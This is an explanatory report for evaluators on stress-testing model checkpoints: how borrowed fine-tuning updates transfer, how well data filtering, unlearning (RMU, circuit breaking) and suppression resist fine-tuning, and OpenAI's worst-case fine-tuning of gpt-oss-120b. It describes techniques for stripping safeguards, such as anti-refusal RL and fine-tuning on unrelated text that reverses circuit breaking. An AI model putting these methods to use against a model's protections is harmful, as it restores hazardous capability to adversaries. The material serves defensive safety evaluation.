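This takes no training. The team tried it between all five of their OLMo 2 7B checkpoints, three from pretraining and two from mid-training. The table gives GSM8K scores, with a column for each checkpoint that received an update and a row for each checkpoint the update came from.

| Update from | 1/3 of pretraining | 2/3 of pretraining | End of pretraining | Middle of mid-training | End of mid-training |
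|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| 1/3 of pretraining | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| 2/3 of pretraining | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| End of pretraining | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Middle of mid-training | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| End of mid-training | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Own fine-tuning | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

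Within pretraining, a fine-tuning update borrowed from another checkpoint gave only part of the gain from fine-tuning the checkpoint itself. The best result was 43% of that gain, when the update from two thirds of the way through pretraining was applied to the last pretraining checkpoint. Within mid-training, borrowed updates worked about as well as direct fine-tuning. Between the two stages they mostly failed, and early updates cut the final checkpoint's score from 65.5 to below 20. Lin and colleagues conclude that the method works when two checkpoints are close enough that the straight line between their weights doesn't pass through a region of bad performance.

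Two releases of a model can also be close enough for a fine-tuning update to transfer between them. The update that turned Llama 3.0 8B into a chat model raised the GSM8K score of the untuned Llama 3.1 8B from 56.6 to 79.8. Meta's own chat version scored 86.5. An update for Turkish raised the newer release's score on a Turkish version of MMLU from 27.7 to 43.2, but one for Sinhala brought no gain.

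A borrowed update can also serve as a starting point for further fine-tuning. When the team added the update from one third of the way through training to the final checkpoint and then fine-tuned the result, it scored 78.6, compared with 75.5 without the update. The two models didn't receive equal amounts of training, because producing the borrowed update had already taken a full fine-tuning run on the same examples. But someone who has already done that run can use its update to give the second run a better start.

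For SFT on a small model, this hardly changes the risk, because repeating the fine-tuning takes little compute. It could matter more for RL, which takes far more. Lin and colleagues report that updates from RL also transferred between model versions. It seems safest to assume that an adversary who has attacked one checkpoint can attack the next with little extra effort, at least until the developer changes the training data.

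Evaluators can also use the method as a quick check, by adding a stored update to each new checkpoint. A high score is a warning, but a low score is almost no evidence that the checkpoint is safe. In this experiment, the final checkpoint scored under 20 with either of the two earliest updates and 75.5 after its own fine-tuning.

### Which points of a run to test

The newest checkpoint comes first. The others are worth adding when the circumstances in the last column don't apply.

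| Checkpoint | Reason to test it | When to leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| The newest | Usually the best after fine-tuning, and the one a thief would take | Never |
| The newest after averaging or a short decay | Shows what an adversary gets by supplying the missing decay | The learning rate has already fallen, or the adversary has a single copy and can't afford a decay |
| A close neighbour of the newest | Wen and colleagues found a 6.5-point difference in transfer between two late Olmo 3 checkpoints | The budget covers only one or two checkpoints |
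| The last before the learning rate falls | May gain more from SFT and lose less general ability | The rate hasn't started to fall |
| The last before a change in training data | The new data may have weakened a relevant skill, and earlier results may no longer apply | The data mixture hasn't changed |
| One from three quarters of the way through | Guards against overtraining | The model has seen fewer than about 200 tokens per weight |

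The 200 tokens per weight in the last row is a cautious guess. Some of the EvoLM models began to lose general ability after 160 tokens per weight, while OLMo-1B declined only at a far higher ratio. Much earlier checkpoints are useful mainly for fitting a forecast like that of Snell and colleagues.

For example, a 32B model might have a planned run of 6 trillion tokens, with a learning rate that stays constant until 5.4 trillion and then falls while the data mixture changes. At 3 trillion tokens, the evaluator would test the newest checkpoint, a neighbour from perhaps 100 billion tokens earlier, and an average of recent checkpoints. At the end of the run, the evaluator would test the final checkpoint, a neighbour, and the checkpoint from 5.4 trillion tokens, where the data mixture and learning rate both start to change. The model would have seen fewer than 200 tokens per weight, so it wouldn't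 need a separate test for overtraining.

If the budget covers RL on only one checkpoint, pass@k before RL is a reasonable way to choose it, since it ranked checkpoints fairly well in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. SFT is usually cheap enough to test every checkpoint.

The risk estimate should be based on the highest score among the checkpoints an adversary could hold, because the adversary can make the same comparison. But the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. With three equally good checkpoints and a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 1.7 points too high on average. Fine-tuning the top-scoring checkpoint again with a new random seed, and reporting only the new score, removes this bias.

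## Testing models whose dangerous knowledge was filtered out or removed

Developers can keep a dangerous subject out of a model by deleting text about it before training, by pushing the model away from it during pretraining, or by disrupting what a finished model has learned. Fine-tuning can undo all of these to some degree. How much fine-tuning it takes depends on when the developer acted, and a checkpoint saved before then has none of the protection.

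Three studies measured that amount on models trained from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out biology that could be relevant to weapons, while Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, and Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless proxy. The results appear to conflict. The filtered biology models resisted 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, but one of the filtered medical models matched an unfiltered model after only 100,000 tokens.

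### Why knowledge removed after training comes back so quickly

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. A widely used method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains the model to move its activations on the unwanted subject towards a random vector, while keeping its activations on other text roughly unchanged. The model then does very badly on the subject. But RMU changes only three of the model's layers, so most of what the model learned probably survives in the others.

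Document filtering deletes whole documents about the subject before training, while token filtering deletes only the words and phrases about it. In both cases, an adversary has to teach the model most of the material. In suppression during pretraining, the developer also periodically trains the model to predict some of the deleted documents badly.

Glarou and Jaggi compared all four on models with 521 million weights. They applied RMU to a model that had already been filtered, so the RMU row in the table shows what unlearning adds to filtering. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. Tokens to parity is the number of training tokens this took. They also measured each model's loss on the correct answers to medical exam questions. The last two columns give this loss in nats per token above the unfiltered model's,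 so a higher number indicates less medical knowledge.

| Method | Tokens to parity | Loss on medical answers before fine-tuning | Loss on medical answers at parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.12M | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Token filtering | 0.18M | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.16M | +5.35 | +1.63 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 1.58M | +5.33 | +2.32 |

Before fine-tuning, the model with RMU seemed to have the least medical knowledge. After about four training steps, its loss on medical answers was almost the same as that of the model with filtering alone. Fine-tuning had reversed nearly all of the added effect of unlearning, but the knowledge gap caused by filtering remained.

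In the same study, Glarou and Jaggi tested the effect of timing more directly. Suppression uses gradient ascent, which changes the weights to raise the loss on chosen text. When they applied it to the finished 521M model, using the same medical documents, the adversary needed only about 5% more text than with filtering alone. When they spread it over pretraining, the adversary needed 13.5 times as much. Only the version applied after training needed an extra term to protect the model's other abilities, but both versions reduced general performance by about the same amount.

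An evaluator therefore can't use a low score before fine-tuning to judge how well a model is protected. The model with RMU and the model with suppression scored equally low, but restoring the knowledge took ten times as much text for one as for the other.

### Filtered biology text in a 6.9B model

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter around a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers on the subject. The strong version deletes every document containing at least two of the terms, which removed about 8% of pretraining documents and 9% of mid-training documents. The weak version does the same in pretraining, but in mid-training it passes the flagged documents to a classifier and deletes only about 5%. In a test on labelled documents, the list caught 98% of the relevant ones, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

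The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself hazardous. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this benchmark, so the team dropped the questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. In a second format, the model never saw the options together, and the team compared the probability it assigned to each one. Guessing gives about 25% in both formats.

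| Filter | Multiple choice | Options scored separately | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering brought the models down to chance when they judged each answer separately. On multiple choice they still scored about 10 points above chance, perhaps because general knowledge of biology is enough to rule out some options. The unfiltered model scored only 18 points above chance, which leaves a narrow range for observing recovery. The team had stopped scaling up training once the model passed 50% on the full benchmark.

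The main attack used four fine-tuning runs per model on papers about the subject, two updating all the weights and two using LoRA. The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. Filtered models were the most resistant in every comparison but one. Circuit breaking did better on the multiple-choice questions when the attack perturbed activations instead of changing weights. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtered models withstand more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by the post-training methods.

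"Resistant" here means slower to learn than the alternatives. The researchers note that 10,000 steps is not many, and they expect data to be a tighter limit than compute. WMDP's documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly hazardous material might be harder to assemble. The researchers' results are also a lower bound on what an adversary could achieve, because a better attack might exist.

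In the first of two further experiments, the team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores did not change. An adversary can therefore reverse some post-training safeguards without any documents on the dangerous subject.

In the second experiment, the team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and supplied the missing information by putting the relevant abstract in the prompt. Filtered models answered well, but models with circuit breaking did not. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract supplied. Someone who stole a filtered checkpoint and had the relevant papers could therefore get much of the benefit without teaching the model any facts. How much this adds to the risk is less clear, because that person could also read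 the papers directly.

### Filtering words instead of whole documents

Dangerous facts also appear in documents about other things, so a filter that works on whole documents must either leave those facts in or discard everything else in the documents too. Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering individual tokens works better. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages and used a small classifier to mark medical tokens. They either masked these tokens, so that the model still read them but didn't learn to predict them, or removed them and put a placeholder in their place.

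Token filtering harmed the models' knowledge of biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with medical tokens removed predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 of the compute for document filtering. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams but did almost as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

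That factor of 7,000 compares two pretraining runs on general web text, only a small part of which is medical. It doesn't measure how much training an attack would take, because an adversary trains only on medical text. Rathi and Radford measured that separately by fine-tuning 1.8B models on PubMed until they matched the unfiltered model.

| Protection of the 1.8B model | Fine-tuning text needed, compared with RMU |
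|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering by masking | 3 times |
| Token filtering by removal | 13 times |

Under every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of pretraining compute. RMU, an unlearning method, weakened fastest as models grew, so the gap between filtering and unlearning widened. It may not keep widening, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through a filter, as Rathi and Radford warn.

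The ratios in the table don't transfer well between studies. Models trained with token removal needed almost nine times as much fine-tuning text as those trained with document filtering here, but only 2.2 times as much in Glarou and Jaggi's 1B models. Their document filter was much more aggressive, which may explain part of the difference. It deleted the fifth of the corpus that looked most medical, which removed 99% of medical documents, but more than half of what it deleted wasn't medical. The threshold that best balanced missing medical documents against deleting non-medical ones would have left 15% of the medical documents in.

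A filter's error rate can matter more than its type. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A poor classifier could still work if they set it to delete anything remotely suspicious, but this somewhat weakened the model's other abilities. An evaluator can therefore learn little from a developer's statement that it filtered the training data unless the developer also reports the share of relevant text that the filter caught.

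### Training a model to be bad at a subject

Glarou and Jaggi alternate two kinds of training step. An ordinary step on the filtered text lowers the loss:

w ← w − η × g(filtered text)

A suppression step on deleted medical documents raises it:

w ← w + c × η × g(medical text)

In this formula, w is the weights, η is the learning rate, and g is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on that text rises fastest. The training program also rescales g, using separate running averages for the two kinds of step. The constant c sets the strength of suppression. It was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. One suppression step followed every 50 ordinary steps, which added about 2% to the compute.

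The next table gives the millions of PubMed tokens each model needed to reach parity.

| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030M | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression multiplied the adversary's work by 3 in the smallest model and by 20 in the largest, with little damage to general text prediction. The factor of 20 is imprecise because the filtered 1B model reached parity after two or three fine-tuning steps of 40,960 tokens each, and one step more or less would change the ratio considerably.

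The trend with size also looks weaker when tokens to parity are measured as a share of pretraining tokens. From the smallest model to the largest, the suppressed models' tokens to parity grew about fivefold while pretraining tokens grew ninefold, so the share fell from 0.017% to 0.010%. A developer can't assume from these four sizes that suppression will hold up better in a frontier model.

In absolute terms, fine-tuning undid every model's protection quickly. At the realistic chip speed used earlier for pricing, training a 1B model on 2.09 million tokens takes one H100 about half a minute and costs a few cents. If medical papers are as long as the biology papers in O'Brien and colleagues' attack, the adversary needs about 340 of them, compared with 16 for the model with filtering alone. The developer used 2% of the pretraining compute, equivalent to about 400 million tokens, to increase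 the number of papers needed by about 320.

How the developer implements suppression also matters. In another trial on 113M models, Glarou and Jaggi let the ordinary and suppression steps share their running averages. Loss on PubMed text rose by 11 nats, compared with half a nat when the averages were separate, and the model also became far worse at biology. Yet both models returned to parity after about the same amount of fine-tuning.

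Other attempts to go beyond filtering have failed. O'Brien and colleagues added false biology documents to mid-training, hoping that learning false information would make the model harder to correct. The documents slowed fine-tuning slightly at best, and in many cases they raised scores on the biology questions. The team suspects that the documents taught the model enough of the field's vocabulary to guess better.

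### How both results can be true

One model resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens and another gave way after 100,000, but the experiments differ in several respects.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6.9B | 113M to 1.03B |
| Pretraining text | 550B tokens | 20 tokens per weight, up to about 21B |
| Subject | Biology related to weapons | Medicine |
| Deleted before training | 8% to 9% of documents (strong filter) | 20% of tokens |
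| Fine-tuning text | Papers on the subject, including those behind the exam questions | PubMed papers in general |
| Measure | Share of exam questions answered correctly | Loss on unseen PubMed papers |
| Result reported | Scores during 10,000 steps | Tokens until the loss matches an unfiltered model |

The measure probably explains most of the gap. Filtering had raised the loss on PubMed text by only about 0.2 nats, so the adversary had little to recover. The unfiltered model that set the target had not been fine-tuned on PubMed, so some of the improvement must come from learning how journal articles are written rather than from learning medicine. Glarou and Jaggi's results on exam questions support this. When the filtered 521M model reached parity on text, its loss on medical answers was slightly higher than before the attack. On average, it gave each token of a correct answer about a fifth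 of the probability that the unfiltered model did. The smaller filtered models also hadn't improved on medical questions when they reached parity on text.

Model size is a less likely explanation, because the larger filtered models needed slightly fewer tokens to reach parity than the smaller ones. A 6.9B model would presumably match its unfiltered counterpart on text loss very early too. The choice of fine-tuning text can't explain the 6.9B model's resistance either, because training on papers that had served as sources for the exam should have helped the adversary. The attack may have been weaker in other ways, since O'Brien and colleagues report a single learning rate while Glarou and Jaggi searched for the fastest one. The subject could matter in either direction, because a filter may miss more of a broad subject like medicine, but a broad subject also takes longer to relearn.

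For most threats, an adversary is more likely to want answers to questions than text that imitates a journal. Reporting only tokens to parity on text would make filtering look almost worthless. Reporting only multiple-choice exam scores can overstate how well filtering works, because the exam may miss partial knowledge that a longer attack could build on.

Longer attacks narrowed some of the differences between methods. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning their two largest models up to 8 and 16 million tokens. On medical questions, the models with suppression still did worse than those with filtering alone. But by the end, the models with suppression did no worse than those with token filtering, so suppression's large advantage at parity came partly from delaying the first improvements.

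None of this shows how a filtered frontier model would respond to fine-tuning on real weapons knowledge. The 6.9B experiment comes closest in subject, but its questions test facts rather than the ability to carry out a procedure. The medical experiments used far smaller models, and each model was pretrained only once.

### Checkpoints from before an intervention begins

All of these attacks started from models at the end of pretraining. A thief may take an earlier checkpoint, and how much dangerous knowledge it contains depends on when the developer began filtering out or removing that knowledge.

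Unlearning happens after pretraining, so every pretraining checkpoint still has whatever the model had learned when it was saved. A developer that relies on unlearning should assume that the theft of any earlier file, including the copy saved just before unlearning, defeats it completely.

Filtering usually applies from the first training step, so every checkpoint benefits. If it starts later, the model has already read the dangerous text. Rathi and Radford found that filtering has most of its effect early in training and is weaker when delayed. Evaluators should test a checkpoint from before filtering began as they would an unfiltered model. They should also test checkpoints from soon after it began, because the model won't have forgotten everything at once.

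The same applies when a developer puts the knowledge back. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer the filtered model to the public and train a second version on the filtered-out text for trusted users. That would protect the public model, but a thief who can reach the company's servers would take the second version.

Glarou and Jaggi compared runs in which suppression began at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, or after 60%. They applied suppression more often in the runs that started it later, so that every run had the same number of suppression steps, and adjusted its strength to keep general performance similar. All the models in the table also had document filtering from the first step.

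| Weights | Start of suppression | Tokens to parity | Compared with filtering alone | Added loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0% | 0.39M | 3.1 times | 1.01 |
| 113M | 20% | 0.38M | 3.0 times | 0.90 |
| 113M | 60% | 0.47M | 3.7 times | 1.18 |
| 224M | 0% | 0.47M | 4.1 times | 0.73 |
| 224M | 20% | 0.71M | 6.1 times | 0.72 |
| 224M | 60% | 0.79M | 6.8 times | 0.96 |
| 521M | 0% | 1.58M | 13.5 times | 0.70 |
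| 521M | 20% | – | – | – |
| 521M | 60% | 1.83M | 16.0 times | 1.02 |
| 1,030M | 0% | 2.09M | 20.4 times | 0.59 |

Starting suppression latest made the finished model hardest to restore at all three sizes where the study tried it. A 113M model with equally frequent suppression from the beginning did worse (2.8 times), so the higher frequency of the later steps doesn't explain the result. But a late start also did more damage to the model's knowledge of biology, which the developer wanted to keep.

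The late start also leaves the weights protected by filtering alone for the first 60% of the run, so a thief who took them then would need only the smaller amount of fine-tuning. At 521M, starting suppression from the beginning kept about 85% of the final resistance, which seems a small loss in return for covering the whole run. But it isn't certain how well an early start protects a half-trained checkpoint, because that checkpoint has received only half of the suppression steps and the study attacked only finished models.

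*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* studies whether models comply with harmful requests, not whether they have the knowledge to fulfil them. The researchers pretrained 1.7B-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, at first using only text without harmful content. After 0%, 20% or 60% of the run, they added safety data: harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, examples of refusals and, in some versions, a special marker inserted into harmful text. They trained one more model on only safe text throughout.

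With ordinary sampling, base models that got the safety data from 20% or 60% of the way through training complied least often, and the model trained only on safe text complied most often. After harmless fine-tuning on GSM8K, starting the safety data at about 20% gave the safest model. With a search procedure that discards candidate answers when the model predicts that the danger marker will come next, starting at 0% was best both before and after fine-tuning. The best start therefore depended on how the model generated its answers, so Glarou and Jaggi oversimplify when they summarise the paper as showing that earlier safety training generally survives fine-tuning better. Models with an earlier start also saw more safety data in total, although the results didn't improve steadily with the amount.

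A checkpoint from before the safety data lacks these refusals, but it may also have less factual knowledge. The rewritten passages keep much of the factual content of the originals, and the model trained on them from the start scored 12.7% on a general-knowledge quiz, compared with 5.8% for the model trained on them from 60% of the way through training. The paper didn't test dangerous facts, but a developer that uses this method shouldn't assume that the checkpoints with the safest behavior also have the least dangerous knowledge.

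O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for weapons-related biology because precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a developer can delete. They suggest it doesn't work for compliance, the tendency to go along with requests, because compliance needs no particular facts and a model can pick it up from almost any text.

| Protection | What a checkpoint from before the start contains | How to treat it |
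|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | Everything the model had learned about the subject so far | As unprotected |
| Filtering from the first step | No such checkpoint exists | As protected, to the extent that the filter caught the relevant text |
| Filtering from later in the run | The dangerous text read before the filter began | As an unfiltered model of the same stage |
| Suppression on top of filtering | Only the gaps left by filtering | As a filtered model without suppression |
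| Refusals and rewritten text | No refusals from the added data, and possibly fewer facts | As a model with no refusals to remove, and with its knowledge still to test |

### Extra tests for a filtered checkpoint

A filtered checkpoint should be compared with an unfiltered model at the same stage of training. Comparing it with the developer's finished model, as one would an ordinary checkpoint, shows little about the filter because the finished model has the same gaps. Few developers will train a frontier model twice, however. A pair of small models, one filtered and one not, can give a rough idea of the filter's effect, though the studies above show that the size of the effect changes with scale. The evaluator should also fine-tune the unfiltered model on the same text as the filtered one. Otherwise the filtered model can match it just by learning the style of the fine-tuning data.

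A short fine-tuning run on unrelated text is a useful first step. If scores on the dangerous subject rise, as they did after circuit breaking, the knowledge was still in the model and an adversary needs no data on the subject to recover it. If scores stay flat, as they did for the filtered models, the evaluator can go on to fine-tune on the subject itself. A flat result on unrelated text isn't evidence of safety, because it shows only that the easiest attack fails.

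The evaluator should then repeat the questions with relevant documents in the prompt, both before and after fine-tuning. This takes little extra work, and combining fine-tuning with documents in the prompt defeated every defence O'Brien and colleagues tried. To represent a real threat, the documents should be ones an adversary could plausibly find, because an abstract chosen for containing the answer makes the task too easy.

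The most obvious missing experiment is to attack filtered checkpoints from different points in one pretraining run. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models, most with intermediate checkpoints. Anyone with a few GPUs and access to the WMDP papers could fine-tune matched pairs from early, middle and late pretraining and see whether the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models grows.

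## Running the fine-tuning test

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b is the fullest public example of a fine-tuning test on dangerous subjects. Before OpenAI published the weights, Wallace and colleagues removed the model's refusals, trained it further in biology and hacking, and compared it with other models and with human experts. An evaluator with a partly trained checkpoint can copy much of the method but shouldn't expect similar gains, because gpt-oss-120b had already been through pretraining and extensive RL.

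The evaluator should choose the measure, the data and the comparison models before training anything, because someone who changes them after seeing the scores can get almost any result.

### A measure that registers change in weak models

Accuracy on a multiple-choice exam can stay at chance while a checkpoint improves. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 5% and a wrong option 60%, and fine-tuning changes these to 30% and 45%. The model still picks the wrong option, so its accuracy on that question stays at zero even though the probability of the correct answer has risen sixfold.

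Answer likelihood, the probability a model gives to the correct answer, registers such changes. But fine-tuning on biology papers makes all biology-sounding answers more likely, including the wrong ones. Comparing the two corrects for this:

M = log p(correct answer) − average of log p(wrong answers)

Each logarithm should be divided by the number of tokens in the answer, so that long answers don't count as unlikely just because they are long. M rises by 0.69 if only the right answer becomes twice as likely per token, and stays the same if the wrong answers do too.

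M is good for tracking progress between checkpoints, but it says little about danger, because nobody knows what value of M makes a model useful to a terrorist. For that, the evaluator needs tasks with written answers or working results, scored by pass@k. A single group of k attempts gives a very noisy estimate. It is better to make more attempts, n, count the successes, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

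where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 successes in 16 attempts, pass@8 is 77%. The formula averages over every group of eight that the evaluator could have drawn from the 16.

### Keeping the training data apart from the test

For the hacking test, Wallace and colleagues used capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. They trained on 264 exercises from high-school, college and unclassified competitions. They used a separate public set, Cybench, to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level exercises for the final score. The third set is necessary because the peak Cybench score during training is partly due to luck.

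A test harder than the training exercises shows whether the skill generalises, but it may miss gains at lower levels. OpenAI couldn't report the fine-tuned model's score on high-school or college exercises because the model had trained on them.

Web access can also leak answers. The team had o3 search for sites with solutions to the exercises and blocked every site it found. They also blocked most pages that named an exercise and any page that contained an exercise's hidden text. They saw no cheating through the browser.

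The training and test data were less clearly separated in biology. OpenAI had built one test with the company Gryphon Scientific to cover tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that rarely appears in print, and the training data included another tacit-knowledge set from the same partnership. Such overlap tends to raise the score. Overestimating capability is the safer error in a worst-case test, but the overlap makes the result less informative about subjects the training didn't cover.

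A new test called TroubleshootingBench avoided most of this problem. Experts with PhDs wrote down laboratory protocols they had used themselves that weren't available online. For each question, they introduced an error into a step and described the result, and the solver had to work out what had gone wrong. After quality checks, 52 protocols remained. Twelve other experts answered one question per protocol to provide a human baseline.

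For factual subjects, the evaluator should divide the material by source document, because two questions based on the same paper may share an answer. A real adversary might still have the papers the exam is based on, as O'Brien and colleagues assumed in their attack on filtered models, so it is worth fine-tuning both with and without those papers. If the score is much higher with them, the adversary's success depends on finding the right text.

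### Comparison runs

A checkpoint's score after fine-tuning depends on what it learned in pretraining and on what the fine-tuning data taught it. To separate the two, the evaluator gives the same fine-tuning to other models.

| Model given the same fine-tuning | What its score helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| Same design, starting from random weights | How many points come from shortcuts in the data, such as favouring the longest option |
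| A model whose developer filtered out the subject | How much the data teach a model that can already read |
| An older finished model | How much the checkpoint adds to a risk the developer has already accepted |
| The finished version of the checkpoint | The reference score for recovered share |

The run from random weights is a useful check on the exam, but it understates how much a model can learn from the fine-tuning data. A few million tokens are far too few to learn a language from, so the model fails even if the text contains every answer. A better control is a filtered model, trained on data with the subject removed, because it can read the text but has not learned the subject. For biology, evaluators can use the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues released, though any difference in size or general ability between those models and the checkpoint will make the comparison less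 clear.

"The same fine-tuning" should mean the same data and the same effort spent on finding good settings for each model, because identical settings would favour whichever model they suited best.

OpenAI's comparisons were less complete. Wallace and colleagues tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, without fine-tuning them. They also tested Perplexity Deep Research, apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate how much web browsing could add to an open model. The upper reference point in biology was a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

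In one comparison, OpenAI gave gpt-oss and o4-mini, a model of similar general ability, the same additional training, which targeted only refusals. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining, but not in o4-mini's. After the anti-refusal training, the two models did about equally well in biology. OpenAI suggests that an adversary may therefore gain little quickly from further pretraining on biology. This is weak evidence, because the models differ in other ways and halving a dataset can leave most of its facts in place.

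### Removing refusals and checking that they are gone

A model that refuses a question gets the same score as one that can't answer it. On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals with a short stage of RL that rewarded compliance. The refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to almost 0%, and scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, stayed about the same.

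Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, recommend measuring knowledge, compliance and the general quality of the text separately. They removed refusals from Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and defined a model's effective dangerous capability as

accuracy × compliance rate

A model that answers 60% of exam questions correctly but complies with only 5% of dangerous requests scores 3%. If fine-tuning raises compliance to 90% without changing accuracy, the score rises to 54%. In experiments, removing refusals raised scores more for larger models, which knew more.

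Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives only a rough summary, because accuracy was measured on multiple-choice questions and compliance on open-ended ones, and a model may comply most readily with the requests it is worst at. It also helps to measure text quality, since careless fine-tuning can produce a model that agrees to everything but writes nonsense.

Developers' labels don't reliably show whether a model still refuses requests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that Meta described some models in a hacking study as "without guardrails" although they still refused requests. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" models without saying how often they refused. An evaluator should therefore report the measured refusal rate alongside the capability score.

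The toolkit from Dombrowski and colleagues is designed for chat models and would need adapting for pretraining checkpoints, which rarely refuse but often give irrelevant replies. It helps to count refusals, irrelevant replies and wrong answers separately. If most replies are irrelevant, the model needs some training in answering questions before its score is informative.

### Fine-tuning and scoring

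The evaluator runs SFT first, then RL if the adversary could afford it and a program or another model can score the attempts. The evaluator can then compare SFT alone, RL alone, and SFT followed by RL on the validation questions, and use the test questions only for the best version.

Wallace and colleagues mainly used RL and gave the model tools during training as well as in the final test. This matters because a model that has never used a browser may get little from one at test time. In biology, the model learned to alternate between reasoning and web searches. Its training data combined public question sets, internal sets, protocols with planted errors, browsing tasks from OpenAI's Deep Research product and the anti-refusal examples. For hacking, it worked in a terminal with standard security-testing software and could also browse the web.

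They tried SFT only for hacking, and training on successful solutions from an internal predecessor of o3 brought no improvement. This result is probably weak evidence about unfinished checkpoints, because the model had already had extensive training as an agent, whereas a pretraining checkpoint would still have to learn how to run a command and read the output.

The number of attempts in the test should reflect what the adversary can check. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program can run thousands of attempts and keep whatever works. Someone attacking a live system risks detection with each one. To estimate how far more attempts would help, the team fitted the formula

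pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the success rate of a single attempt and α describes how much repeated attempts resemble each other. If α is 1, attempts are independent. A smaller α means that the model tends to repeat its mistakes. With a p of 5%, for example, 367 attempts would almost certainly succeed if α were 1, but would succeed only 63% of the time if α were 0.5. The team's fit put the number needed to solve 75% of the professional exercises at 367. That is an extrapolation, since they made far fewer attempts.

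Other ways of using more computing on each question helped little. Letting several copies of the model vote on the answer didn't improve the biology scores. Having the model choose the best of several possible next steps raised the hacking scores by only a few points.

### What OpenAI found and why it released the model

Fine-tuning improved gpt-oss substantially in biology. The table compares the fine-tuned model with o3 and with the three open-weight models.

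| Biology test | Expert baseline | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | 20% | Worse | No clear difference |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in protocols) | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile of experts | Worse | Better than all three |

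On the long-form questions, the model rose from zero to above the expert baseline, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still scored below the experts at debugging protocols, even though the team had built training data for that skill. In four further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

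Fine-tuning hardly changed the hacking results. The score on professional exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, where the model had to chain several steps together, every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues say fine-tuning helped so little partly because the two main sources of improvement in biology were missing. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4% of cases. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early.

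An unfinished checkpoint would probably have more of these general weaknesses. An evaluator who trains it only on hacking exercises could mistake clumsiness with tools for a lack of hacking knowledge, so the fine-tuning should include general practice with tools.

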